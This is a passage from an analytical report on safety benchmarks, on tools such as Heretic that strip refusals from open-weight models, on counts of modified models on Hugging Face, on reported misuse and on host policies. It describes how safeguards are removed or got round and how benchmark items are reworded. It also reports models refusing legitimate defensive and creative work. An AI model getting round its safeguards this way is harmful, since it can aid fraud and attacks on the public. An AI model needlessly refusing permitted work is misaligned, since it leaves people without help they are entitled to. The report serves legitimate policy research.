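Some sets fall between these cases. *GuidedBench* gives each harmful question a list of scoring points, with examples, so that graders look for particular content instead of relying on a general impression. This should make grading more consistent, which Young and Moody's review suggests the field needs. But a list of what a good answer must include is also a partial outline of the answer, and the set's licence lets people share and adapt it if they give credit. The outline gives away almost nothing when the question is about writing an abusive message, but for a question about a weapon, it would be safer to publish the question and restrict the scoring points.

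Harmless multiple-choice questions, such as WMDP's, have a related problem, because people can change their form. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI took the chemistry questions that an automatic safety filter judged dangerous and rewrote them as open questions to see whether models would refuse. The purpose was good, and the rewriting took little work. Publishers who make a question safer by changing its form should expect that other people can reverse the change.

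### Publishing a set together with a removal tool

A joint release like FAR.AI's toolkit makes researchers' results easier to compare, but the tests add very little for someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse. That person can check the altered model with a few questions of their own or with any public prompt set. Adding a removal tool to a set that is already public makes a much larger difference, because the set alone can't alter a model. Most of the risk of a joint release therefore comes from the tool, while the tests provide most of its value for measurement. An author who wants to justify publishing both should explain why researchers need the tool to be public, since the usefulness of the tests doesn't establish that.

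The combination is more worrying if it includes a test of hazardous knowledge. Russinovich found that different ways of removing refusals can produce models of different quality, and a user who can measure what each version knows can keep the best one. FAR.AI's toolkit contains such a test, based on WMDP. The added danger is probably small, because WMDP was already public and is a poor measure of practical help. It would be larger if the package included realistic questions with expert answers.

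Researchers sometimes need prompts and an unrestricted model at the same time. When Souly and colleagues tested automatic graders, few of their jailbreaks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so they had too few harmful replies to grade. They added Dolphin, a model already retrained to remove its safety behaviour, so they didn't need a tool for modifying a model themselves. With Dolphin included, they showed that searching replies for refusal phrases overestimated the success of jailbreaks by almost half the scale, compared with human judgement, while their own grader was nearly unbiased.

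### Choosing how to release a set

A publisher can choose from several forms of release, and can use different ones for different parts of the same set.

| Form of release | Example | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | StrongREJECT, XSTest | Anyone can repeat the test and look for faults | Developers can train on it, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Gated release | SORRY-Bench | Most research use, with some control over copying | Easy sharing, and open discussion of individual prompts |
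| Public sample, private test | Xie and colleagues' proposal for SORRY-Bench | Protection against training to the test | Outside checks on the private part |
| Filtered questions | HarmBench's edited passages | Public testing with fewer hazardous details | Evidence about the most dangerous requests |
| Scores only | Young and Moody's unpublished coding benchmark | Secrecy of the prompts | Fair comparison, repetition and checking |

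SORRY-Bench is lightly gated. According to *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset* (2025), users agree not to pass the requests on or train models with them for harmful purposes, and the researchers can require a user to delete every copy at any time. Companies and academics may use it for research and evaluation. The page recorded 1,129 downloads in a month, so the terms haven't prevented people from using it.

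The same terms probably do little to stop a determined wrongdoer, who can accept a licence and ignore it. Xie and colleagues also point out that many comparable sets are already public, and they adapted a small part of their own from such sets. The gate does keep the requests off ordinary web pages, where a developer might collect them by accident, and it gives the researchers grounds to complain if somebody republishes them. But the terms also stop a critic who thinks a request is unfair from freely printing it, and Souly and colleagues exposed the faults in earlier sets through that kind of criticism.

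Keeping part of a test private deals with contamination more directly. The publisher releases enough examples to show what the test is like and keeps the rest for occasional use. If a model does much better on the public part than on a private part of equal difficulty, the developer has probably trained on the public part. HarmBench's split into 100 and 410 requests doesn't give this protection because both parts are public. Xie and colleagues suggested adding a private portion to SORRY-Bench in future.

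A tester can keep prompts private more easily with open-weight models, which can run on an isolated computer. The developer of a closed model could record the whole private portion during one round of testing, so the tester would need a promise that the company won't keep the prompts, or a steady supply of new ones. Outsiders also have to trust the tester, who might have written poor prompts or have a reason to favour one company. Letting a few independent reviewers read the private portion would reduce that problem, as long as the company under test doesn't choose them.

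Publishing only scores protects the prompts best but gives readers the least to rely on. Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but were more willing to write a working program for the same purpose, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If that is right, a test of ordinary questions could seriously overestimate a coding model's safety. However, they had not published the benchmark, so nobody else could examine the prompts or regrade the replies.

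The best form of release therefore depends on the questions. Harmless questions that expose over-refusal can be public, since they help nobody do harm and developers need to see which ones their models get wrong. Ordinary harmful requests can be public too, preferably with a private portion that the publisher renews. Requests that contain hazardous details are better shared only after the publisher checks who is asking, and expert answers need tighter control than their questions. Whatever a publisher holds back, it can still release the grading rule, the number of prompts on each subject and how often graders agreed. These details give a malicious reader very little help, and without them other people can't tell what a figure like 97 out of 100 means.

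## How the supply of modified models changed after a tool was released

Critics of Heretic believe a lack of skill was keeping people from modifying models. If so, people should have made many more modified models after the tool came out in November 2025. 10a Labs published the most detailed count in September 2026. It covers the 22 months before Heretic's release and roughly the first four and a half months after, which is long enough to show a change but not to establish its cause.

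### How 10a Labs found the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 repositories. GPT-5 then classified them and rejected 30 percent as false matches, leaving 12,360 published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
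| Compressed copies of modified models | 8,164 |
| Merges, which blend modified models with others | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |

An "original" is a repository in which somebody has altered a model's safety behaviour. Two people who alter the same Qwen model produce two originals, so the 3,471 originals came from a smaller number of models.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so it is unknown how many ordinary models it included or how many modified ones it excluded. A constant error rate would have little effect on a before-and-after comparison. If one in five of the models GPT-5 accepted were ordinary ones throughout, both monthly averages would be too high by the same proportion, and the ratio between them would still be correct.

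Errors that changed over time would be worse. Many people tag models made with Heretic as "heretic", which makes them easy to find, but someone who retrained a model in 2024 may have described it vaguely or not at all. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that only 67 percent of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page where a maker describes a model. 10a Labs also dated repositories by when people published them, but its search would have missed any that had already been deleted, and owners had had more time to delete older ones. Both problems would make the count of modified models from before Heretic too low.

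### Why there are more copies than originals

People compress modified models by storing each weight less precisely, so that the models fit on ordinary computers. A model with 8 billion parameters might shrink from about 16 gigabytes to 4 or 5.

The originals averaged 2.4 copies each, but the number varied widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two.

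Mostly, different people make the modified models and repackage them. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that made originals and 1,011 that repackaged them, and only 24 percent of the makers did both. Most makers (61 percent) published a single model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the copies. The largest made 36 percent, using a partly automated system and a public page where people can request a particular model. So a hobbyist can publish a modified model and leave it to a stranger to make it usable on a laptop. Businesses benefit too. After one company that sells access to chatbots commissioned a modified model, community accounts repackaged it 73 times.

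People repackage ordinary models in the same way. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries on Hugging Face who compress and adapt other people's models. Modified models made up only 6 percent of the output of one of the three accounts that made most of the copies. A distribution system therefore already existed when Heretic was released, so each model made with the tool could reach more people than a similar model could have a few years earlier.

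### Output before and after Heretic

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 22 months | About 4.5 months |
| Originals per month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Known makers by the end of the period | About 640 | Over 1,055 |
| Makers added per month | About 29 | About 92 |

Monthly output of modified models rose to 3.8 times its earlier average after Heretic was released. New makers appeared roughly three times as fast, based on dividing the total number of makers by the number of months. This rate is a better comparison than the total, which could only rise because 10a Labs kept counting people who had stopped. Heretic's users also made more models each, averaging 4.6, compared with 2.1 for people who retrained models on examples without refusals. About half of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent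 of people who used retraining methods.

10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was 55.5 percent of the modified models released that month. The share was still 54 percent in early 2026.

If the 132 models with Heretic's label were 55.5 percent of the originals published in November, the total was about 238, and about 106 did not carry the label. Those 106 are 19 percent above the earlier average of 89. Some of the growth therefore seems unrelated to the tool, but 10a Labs' comparison of 89 with 338 attributes all of it to Heretic.

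### How much of the rise Heretic caused

Output could have been rising even though it averaged 89 models a month. Suppose, with invented figures, that it rose steadily from 40 models in January 2024 to 138 in October 2025, which would give the same average. At that pace, people would have made about 151 models a month over the next four and a half months without any new tool. Heretic's contribution would then be about 187 a month rather than 249.

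People also had more reason to modify models, because developers kept releasing better ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of the main open-weight language models grew sixfold between March 2025 and March 2026. Interest in open-weight models was therefore growing quickly regardless of Heretic, although downloads of ordinary models can't show how many modified ones people would have made without it. The models people modify also depend on what is available. Models of Chinese origin went from 1 percent of the new repositories 10a Labs counted in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because Alibaba's Qwen models had become so widely used. Alibaba released another popular series, Qwen3.5, in February 2026, in the middle of the period after Heretic's release.

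Missing labels make the tool's share harder to estimate. Over the whole period, 21 percent of originals had no indication of how they were altered, and another 17 percent were evidently abliterated but had no tool listed. If the same proportions held in November, about 90 of the 106 models without Heretic's label had no tool listed, and some of them may have been made with Heretic. In that case, use of the other methods had not grown, and may even have declined as people switched to Heretic.

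Switching matters because some Heretic users already knew how to remove refusals and would have done it another way, so not every model made with Heretic is an extra one. The table shows how much the number of extra models depends on what those users would have done. 10a Labs did not report Heretic's share for December separately, so the table uses an assumed share of about 55 percent for that month too.

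| What would have happened without Heretic | Models per month without it | Added by Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Output would have stayed at its earlier average | 89 | 249 |
| People would have made only the models that don't carry Heretic's label | 152 | 186 |
| People would have made those, and half of the Heretic models by other means | 245 | 93 |

Heretic probably caused a large part of the increase. November's total was 2.7 times the earlier average, and a gradual trend would not normally produce such a jump in the same month as a new tool. Qwen3.5 can't explain the jump because it came out three months later. The influx of new makers also suggests that Heretic did more than speed up the work of experienced people, although some of the new accounts could belong to existing makers.

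Publicity doesn't explain the early jump very well. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, charts how many GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) Heretic, and the number rises steeply only after February 2026. By then the tool had accounted for more than half of new originals for months. Its first users were probably enthusiasts who followed such projects closely, which makes it more likely that some would have modified models without it.

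Monthly counts would help to separate these explanations, particularly if they also covered ordinary retrained models. If those had nearly quadrupled over the same months, Heretic would explain much less of the increase in modified models.

### More models, or sooner

The number of originals is also an imperfect guide to how much the tool changed what people can get, because a twentieth modified version of the same Qwen model adds very little compared with the first modified version of a new model.

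According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular open-weight models appear less than three days after release. In the summer of 2026, it found repositories advertising an abliterated version of an Alibaba model within a day. These findings are a reason to doubt that a new model's refusals will protect the public for a few months.

But they don't show that Heretic shortened the wait. A specialist with the right code ready could also have altered a new model in a day, and popular models attract specialists. Finding out would require the same measurement for models released in 2024 and early 2025. Less popular models would be especially informative, because an expert might never have bothered with them, while someone with an automatic tool can work through a long list of models.

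### Applications began to multiply earlier

10a Labs also searched GitHub to see what people build with modified models. It found 44,705 possible repositories and narrowed them down to 1,643 applications that use a modified model, recommend one or select one by default. People created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed. 10a Labs attributes it to easier distribution, especially through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models from its own library. A developer can add one of these models to an application with a single command. Of the 1,643 applications, 43 percent mention Ollama in their instructions and 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powers 30 percent of the applications, largely because it was readily available in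 Ollama's library. Its maker had been retraining models since long before Heretic.

Developers used a small part of the modified models that existed, and chose ones that were easy to install. This weakens the idea that a shortage of such models was holding them back. Hundreds more original uploads on Hugging Face would make little difference to a developer who picks a familiar name from a menu.

However, the evidence for Ollama's role also rests on timing, so it needs the same caution as the evidence for Heretic's. Lambert and Brand describe a wave of very capable Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2025, and better models would also have encouraged people to build applications. Heretic may also have had a later effect that the figures don't show, because applications take time to write and the data stop in early March 2026.

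### What "explicitly malicious" includes

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. It defined these as applications designed for hacking, fraud or making malicious software, or for "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails".

Some of them clearly belong in that category. Nine repositories were dedicated generators of malicious software, and at least one application was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot that its makers sold to criminals. But a hacking program may be meant for testing the security of one's own network, and it is often impossible to tell from its public description. The final part of the definition, exploiting the absence of guardrails, is broader still. It covers someone who builds a chatbot for erotic fiction because ordinary models refuse to write it, though that person is not obviously doing anything malicious.

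The totals suggest that the definition covered much more than cybercrime. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, which is unlikely, and the categories did not overlap, at least 145 of the 411 would be something else, such as general chatbots, sexual roleplay or programs for processing documents.

The other 75 percent were "ambiguous", meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. No application was classed as harmless, although 16 percent of the total were for processing documents. With only these two categories, the classification can't show what proportion of applications are benign, and it makes 25 percent sound like a minimum. As with the models, nobody checked the classification against human judgement.

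It also doesn't measure how much people use the malicious applications. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so many are probably small personal projects. A few could still do serious damage, since one criminal with a good tool can defraud many people. Finding out whether any do would take evidence about particular applications and their victims.

### Six thousand or twenty-nine thousand

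Published counts of modified models vary widely. In May 2026, WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives more than 6,500 for July. In late September, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already identified over 11,000 models, and Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories the same year.

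| Date of count | Number | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (published) | Over 11,000 | Models identified partly by their links to other models and to harmful datasets | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| Early March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets, sorted by GPT-5 | 10a Labs |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated | WYSU |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Stokel-Walker |
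| Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | CBS News |

The last three rows don't establish a fivefold increase between May and September. The May count was about half of what 10a Labs had found two months earlier, although the number of modified models had not halved. Searching for "abliteration" misses most models whose refusals were removed by retraining instead. Tags are also optional. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also traced which models were made from which others, so it could find modified models whose makers had not advertised the change.

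The figure of 29,000 is more comparable to 10a Labs' 12,360, because both count repositories and include many that hold copies. Real growth could explain much of the difference. If people had kept making 338 originals a month after early March, there would have been about 5,700 by late September, or about 19,000 repositories after adding 2.4 copies of each. The remaining 10,000 could reflect faster growth, a broader search or false matches. An advertisement is also only the uploader's claim. If 30 percent of the 29,000 were false matches, as in 10a Labs' initial search, about 20,000 would remain. That is close to the projected 19,000, but the agreement may be a coincidence.

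The comparison of 600 with 6,000 is more useful for measuring growth because both figures count the same label on the same site. But some of the increase reflects a change in vocabulary, since "abliterated" was a new word in 2024 and some makers who would once have written "uncensored" later adopted it. None of these counts is wrong, but anyone who quotes one should say whether it includes copies. The best available figure for the number of times somebody altered a model is 10a Labs' 3,471, which was already out of date when the study appeared.

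### Downloads are not users

Orr's headline says that millions of people are downloading dangerous models, but his article reports millions of downloads. The two can differ enormously.

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests for information about a file that don't download it, so its figures don't show how many people downloaded a model. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that repeat downloads by the same person count separately, as they did in Sokhansanj's total. Download figures can overstate the number of people even more for compressed copies, because a repository often offers the same model in several sizes. In the most common format, someone who copies the whole repository adds one download for each file.

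Software also downloads models automatically. Longpre and colleagues had better data than the public has and counted each user only once a day, but they still found implausibly high download totals for old models, because outdated programs kept loading them. *Learning From the Best (2026)* compared downloads with likes, which require a person to log in and click a button. The correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put models in the same order.

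Download counts can also understate how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand point out that an organisation may download a model once and then run its own copy for everyone it serves. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging service Telegram, where a single copy of a model can answer a whole channel. Hugging Face's figures also leave out people who get a model through Ollama's library.

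Hugging Face's download figures can help to rank modified models by popularity, but not to count the people who use them. Lambert and Brand found that other measures of use broadly agree with downloads about which open-weight models are popular. But if a hobbyist's test program fetched a modified model every night for 30 nights, and someone else downloaded it once to run a chatbot for 500 people, Hugging Face would record 31 downloads, although 501 people had used the model.

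## Reported uses of modified models

An exact count of the people who have a modified model would not show what they do with it. Reports of use are better evidence of that, and the strongest would be confirmation that somebody used a modified model in a crime. Nearly all the public reports are weaker: a person's claim to have used a model, a recommendation on a forum, or a demonstration by journalists or researchers of what a model will answer. There seems to be no public case in which investigators confirmed that a modified model helped someone carry out a terrorist attack or a fraud.

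### An extremist's chatbot

The best-documented use by an extremist is a chatbot that Tech Against Terrorism found in 2026. According to LBC, a self-identified Nazi removed a model's guardrails and sold access for $14.88, a number with a special meaning for neo-Nazis. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and toxins. It is evidence of one seller, not of an attack or a radicalised child, although LBC's headline describes extremists stripping chatbots to plan attacks and radicalise children. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism said he feared a teenager having a "Nazi coach on call".

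LBC says that the seller removed the guardrails, but Hadley's own words suggest that he took a copy somebody else had already altered. If so, he only had to download the model and didn't need a removal tool.

### Plots and attacks that involved AI

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. It covers violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, according to the launch announcement shared by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The link to these deaths doesn't show that the attackers would have failed without AI.

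The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes a car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism says that the plotters' engineer had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. ChatGPT is a closed assistant, so the plotters could not have altered its weights. Experts say in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find such information without AI, and the engineer's use of YouTube fits that view.

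The tracker's total covers AI of every kind, and there seems to be no published breakdown by type of model. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism's October report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This can hardly refer to AI in general, because the organisation had announced the 30 cases three months earlier. It most likely refers to modified models, in which case none of the tracker's cases is known to involve one, unless the chatbot is on the list. If it refers only to the 13 modified models that the organisation tested, some of the cases may have involved other modified models.

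Other accounts of terrorists using AI don't show that they used modified models. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites evidence that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda and attack planning. This shows the groups' interest, but not which models their members use. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) attributes deaths to extremists who got round chatbots' safety filters, which sounds more like cleverly worded prompts than altered weights. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence on either point.

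In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, called the threat from generative AI "purely theoretical" without further evidence of use. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* reports that he expected any gains to be incremental, and greater for lone attackers than for organised groups. His description stopped being true of AI in general after the Delhi bombing four months later, but it still roughly fits modified models. That could change if ordinary assistants become better at refusing, because people who now get what they want from ChatGPT would have more reason to use modified models.

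### What criminal services run on

The most thorough study of criminal use is *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, in which Zilong Lin and colleagues looked for applications built on uncensored models. They identified the models that commercial websites used from settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic. Two security professionals read the instructions and code of the projects on GitHub.

| Applications using uncensored models | Commercial websites | GitHub projects |
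|---|---|---|
| Total | 52 | 229 |
| Sexual role-play | 37 | 11 |
| Sexual storytelling | 8 | 3 |
| Hacking and malicious code | 10 | 0 |
| Classed as malicious | 43 | 14 |

Some websites offered more than one service. Lin and colleagues counted all three types as cybercriminal, although role-play and fiction about adults are legal in many countries. Only ten of the 52 websites offered help with hacking or malicious code, which can also help people test their own systems. The researchers judged that most of the GitHub projects had benign purposes.

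One role-play service with over 14,000 active users ran partly on two Dolphin models, which it had renamed. Lin and colleagues cite a report by the news site 404 Media that hacked data from the service contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts, but some users disguised theirs to get past the ban. The hacked data is probably the best evidence that modified models have contributed to serious misuse by many people. But the service also offered closed models, including GPT-4, to customers who paid more, so the prompts alone don't show which model answered them.

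The study's definition of "uncensored" also includes models that never had refusals to remove. Its most downloaded example, an early Mistral model, had no safeguards when Mistral released it. Sellers of WormGPT, the criminal chatbot, claimed to use GPT-J, another model without safety training. One GitHub project used a third such model to imitate Hitler. A ban on removal tools would not have affected any of these cases. The study came out before Heretic, so it can't show whether Heretic helped criminals.

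### Claims and recommendations

WYSU reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a message in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State in which someone said they had used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing of Trump Tower. The message shows that at least one sympathiser knew such models existed and wanted others to think they had used one. It doesn't establish which model it was, whether the answer was correct or whether the person meant to act.

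Several accounts on X also said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. These claims are easier to believe, because making pornography requires nothing beyond the model. Whether this is misuse depends on whom the pornography depicts and whether they consented.

A user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. This report is unusual because it connects the tool with a specific crime someone wanted to commit. It is good evidence that some criminals know about Heretic, but not that the user who asked installed it or defrauded anyone.

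Criminals were already sharing advice about uncensored models before Heretic existed. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty of those promoted applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the malicious chatbots that criminals sell. Beginners could therefore already follow an expert's guide, although an automatic tool would save time for both.

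### Demonstrations by journalists and researchers

The Financial Times and Alice removed the safeguards from a Meta model in their May 2026 test. Futurism reports that they also questioned a modified version of Google's Gemma 3, which gave instructions for a chemical attack, produced a program for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

The instructions and programs may be wrong, and Futurism's account mentions no check of whether they would have worked. But the story about child abuse is direct evidence of what the model can do when misused, because such a story doesn't have to work to be harmful.

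Alice has a commercial interest in the subject. It tests models for AI developers, and on its website it announces partnerships with two of them, Inflection AI and AI21. It also calls modified models "the perfect accomplice" there. Developers who worry about such models have more reason to hire the company. This gives Alice a reason to pick frightening examples, but it doesn't make the test false, since many other people have removed refusals from models. Alice also supplied the report about the scam caller, so the two pieces of evidence are less independent than they look.

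CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism gave the same request to Falcon3-7B and an abliterated copy of it. The tester claimed to be a terrorist and asked for help setting up a fake charity. The original model refused to help make the charity look legitimate and suggested volunteering for a real one. The abliterated copy listed 12 tactics, but a long list doesn't mean the tactics would deceive a bank or a regulator.

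### Evidence of legitimate use

Supporters of modified models also rely heavily on possible uses. In NPR's article, Samuel Hunter suggests that police could use the models to simulate a terrorist attack, but the article names no police force that has done so. Noam Schwartz of Alice mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals. His view deserves some weight because his company profits from concern about these models, but the article gives no case to support it.

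In the best-known example from cybersecurity, advanced closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its servers. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders. But the company solved the problem with Chinese open-weight models, and CBS News doesn't say that anyone had modified them. Unmodified open-weight models may be enough for some of the work that people cite to justify modified ones.

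The use of modified models in moderation research is better documented, because researchers publish their methods. Souly and colleagues, for example, needed harmful replies to test automatic graders and generated them with the modified model Dolphin. A company training a filter to recognise abusive messages could use a modified model in the same way. Few people do this work, so it is a stronger argument for giving them access than for giving everyone access.

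Fiction and role-play are reported much more often than offensive cybersecurity. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of 11,598 uncensored models and found 3,446 that advertised sexual role-play, 2,369 that advertised sexual storytelling and 413 that advertised offensive cybersecurity. The models' makers wrote these descriptions, which don't record actual use, but the websites show a similar pattern. Adults writing sexual fiction about adults have a real need for modified models, since ordinary models often refuse such work.

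The case for using modified models as private assistants is less clear. The GitHub projects include programs for processing documents, voice assistance and medical advice, and their users may want to keep personal information on their own computers. Any open-weight model offers that privacy, modified or not. Removing refusals helps only if the original model keeps refusing reasonable requests, such as questions about a medicine or a violent passage in a legal document.

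### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto company founded in 2025, sells access to modified models. Customers use them through a website or their own software, so they don't have to alter a model or own a computer that can run it. Gizmodo reports that at the end of August 2026 the company launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, for offensive security work and other tasks that ordinary models refuse.

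Abliteration.ai argues that defenders need to reproduce an attack to find out whether their systems can withstand it. A co-founder who goes by Devon said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Some security companies value such models for advanced testing, while others prefer to train an existing model further for the job.

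As of September, the company had not introduced robust identity checks. It offered customers a moderation layer, which helps a business set limits on what its users see but doesn't stop a customer with bad intentions. It told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that it was working on preventing violence. The National reports that Tech Against Terrorism wants sellers to verify the identity of anyone who uses a modified model that fails an independent test.

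Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports that in TechCrunch's own test the service agreed to write code for stealing passwords from a browser and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. A security tester might need the code, but the help with the pathogen weakens the defensive argument because it has no obvious use in computer security. The company already blocks two subjects, so it could presumably block biological weapons too without hindering defenders.

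In October the company released a cheaper model and advertised that it keeps no record of what customers send or receive. Defenders may want this because their requests can reveal weaknesses in a client's system. But without records the company can't review a conversation after a crime, so it has given up much of the oversight that a hosted service makes possible.

Critics of Abliteration.ai mostly make predictions. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen expects a grey market in similar services. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Wright also reports that Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's guardrails, found that the altered model failed every test of refusal, and concluded that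 state and non-state actors would probably use models like it to cause harm. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest too. None of these critics cites a crime by an Abliteration.ai customer. In its public case for the service, the company describes what defenders could do with it but cites no attack that one of them stopped.

### Why private use leaves few traces

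No company has a record of what someone asks a modified model running on their own computer. Investigators would have to examine the computer, recognise the model and find saved text, or hear about it from the user. Someone who uses ChatGPT also leaves information with OpenAI, so cases involving ordinary assistants are more likely to become public.

As a rough calculation, suppose that none of 30 known plots involving AI used a modified model. If those 30 were a random sample of all such plots, modified models could still account for up to about 10 percent of them, with 95 percent confidence. If investigators were only a third as likely to discover a plot when it involved a modified model, the upper limit would rise to about 24 percent. The true share could also be zero, and the calculation is not evidence that hidden cases exist.

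The lack of confirmed cases is much weaker evidence against the use of modified models in fraud than in terrorism. After a bombing, police usually seize the suspects' computers and try to reconstruct the preparations, so repeated use of modified models would probably come to light eventually. A fraud victim who hears a voice or reads an email has no way to tell which model wrote the words, and many victims never go to the police.

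Harmless use is just as hard to detect as harmful use. A novelist who writes a murder scene with a modified model, or a clinic that uses one to summarise patients' notes, has no reason to announce it. Surveys of people who download these models could reveal some harmless use, but criminals would be the least likely to answer honestly.

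## Restricting release: hosts, licences, law and vetted access

Private use of modified models leaves few traces, so people who want to restrict them try to act earlier, through the sites that host tools and models, the licences on the original weights, and the law. Authors can also restrict their own work by releasing only part of it.

### What Hugging Face and GitHub prohibit

Hugging Face's published restrictions depend on what content is for, not on whether a model refuses requests. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks websites' terms, recorded them in May 2026 as covering content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

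The first rule applies to a model altered to answer everything only if the uploader advertises it for break-ins, since the alteration was not designed for break-ins in particular. The second rule could apply more widely, because an altered model will often write malicious code when asked. But Young and Moody found that ordinary coding models sometimes do so too, and a literal reading of the second rule would force Hugging Face to remove many of them.

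Another rule comes closer to banning modified models. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps in advance to reduce the risk that people will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Deliberately removing a model's refusals increases that risk, so Hugging Face could use this rule against most abliterated models. The thousands still on the site suggest that it doesn't read the rule that way.

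Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate case by case, beyond the categories it lists. ConductAtlas points out that the company gives no criteria or procedure for this. The company can therefore act quickly against a new danger, but uploaders can't predict what it will remove.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that the company "regularly acts on datasets, models, and Spaces that go against its content policy". (Spaces are small applications that run on the site.) Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to ban models stripped of their safeguards. Jernite replied that the organisation's report contained recommendations "incompatible with open research", but he did not specify which ones in the statement that CBS News quoted.

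In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. On 11 November Stokel-Walker reported that another altered version from the same uploader was still on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other accounts also remained, including one whose makers said they had built it for offensive security and tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

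The published rules don't explain the difference either. If the model was removed because of its name, an uploader could comply by deleting a few words from the name and posting the same weights again. That would make the model slightly harder for criminals to find, but also make such models harder for researchers to count.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that distributing the finished models to everyone is a different matter. His objection applies more to Hugging Face, where people download ready-to-use models, than to GitHub, where they mostly get code.

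GitHub's rules are more favourable to tools such as Heretic. GitHub prohibits using the site in "direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm", but expressly allows "dual-use content", including research on malicious software. It adopted this policy in 2021, after security researchers criticised it for removing code for a working attack on Microsoft's email servers. If abuse of such content becomes widespread, GitHub can restrict a particular item, usually by making people log in to see it.

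Users run a removal tool on their own copy of a model, so the tool doesn't attack anyone's computer. Any crime comes later and involves different software. GitHub would therefore need a new rule, or a much broader reading of the existing one, to exclude Heretic.

### Deleting originals or acting on repackagers

A host removing modified models would have to choose where to start. 10a Labs argues that deleting the original uploads achieves little, because copies remain on other accounts and sites. The originals also come from many people. The 22 most prolific makers account for only 31 percent of them, whereas three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies.

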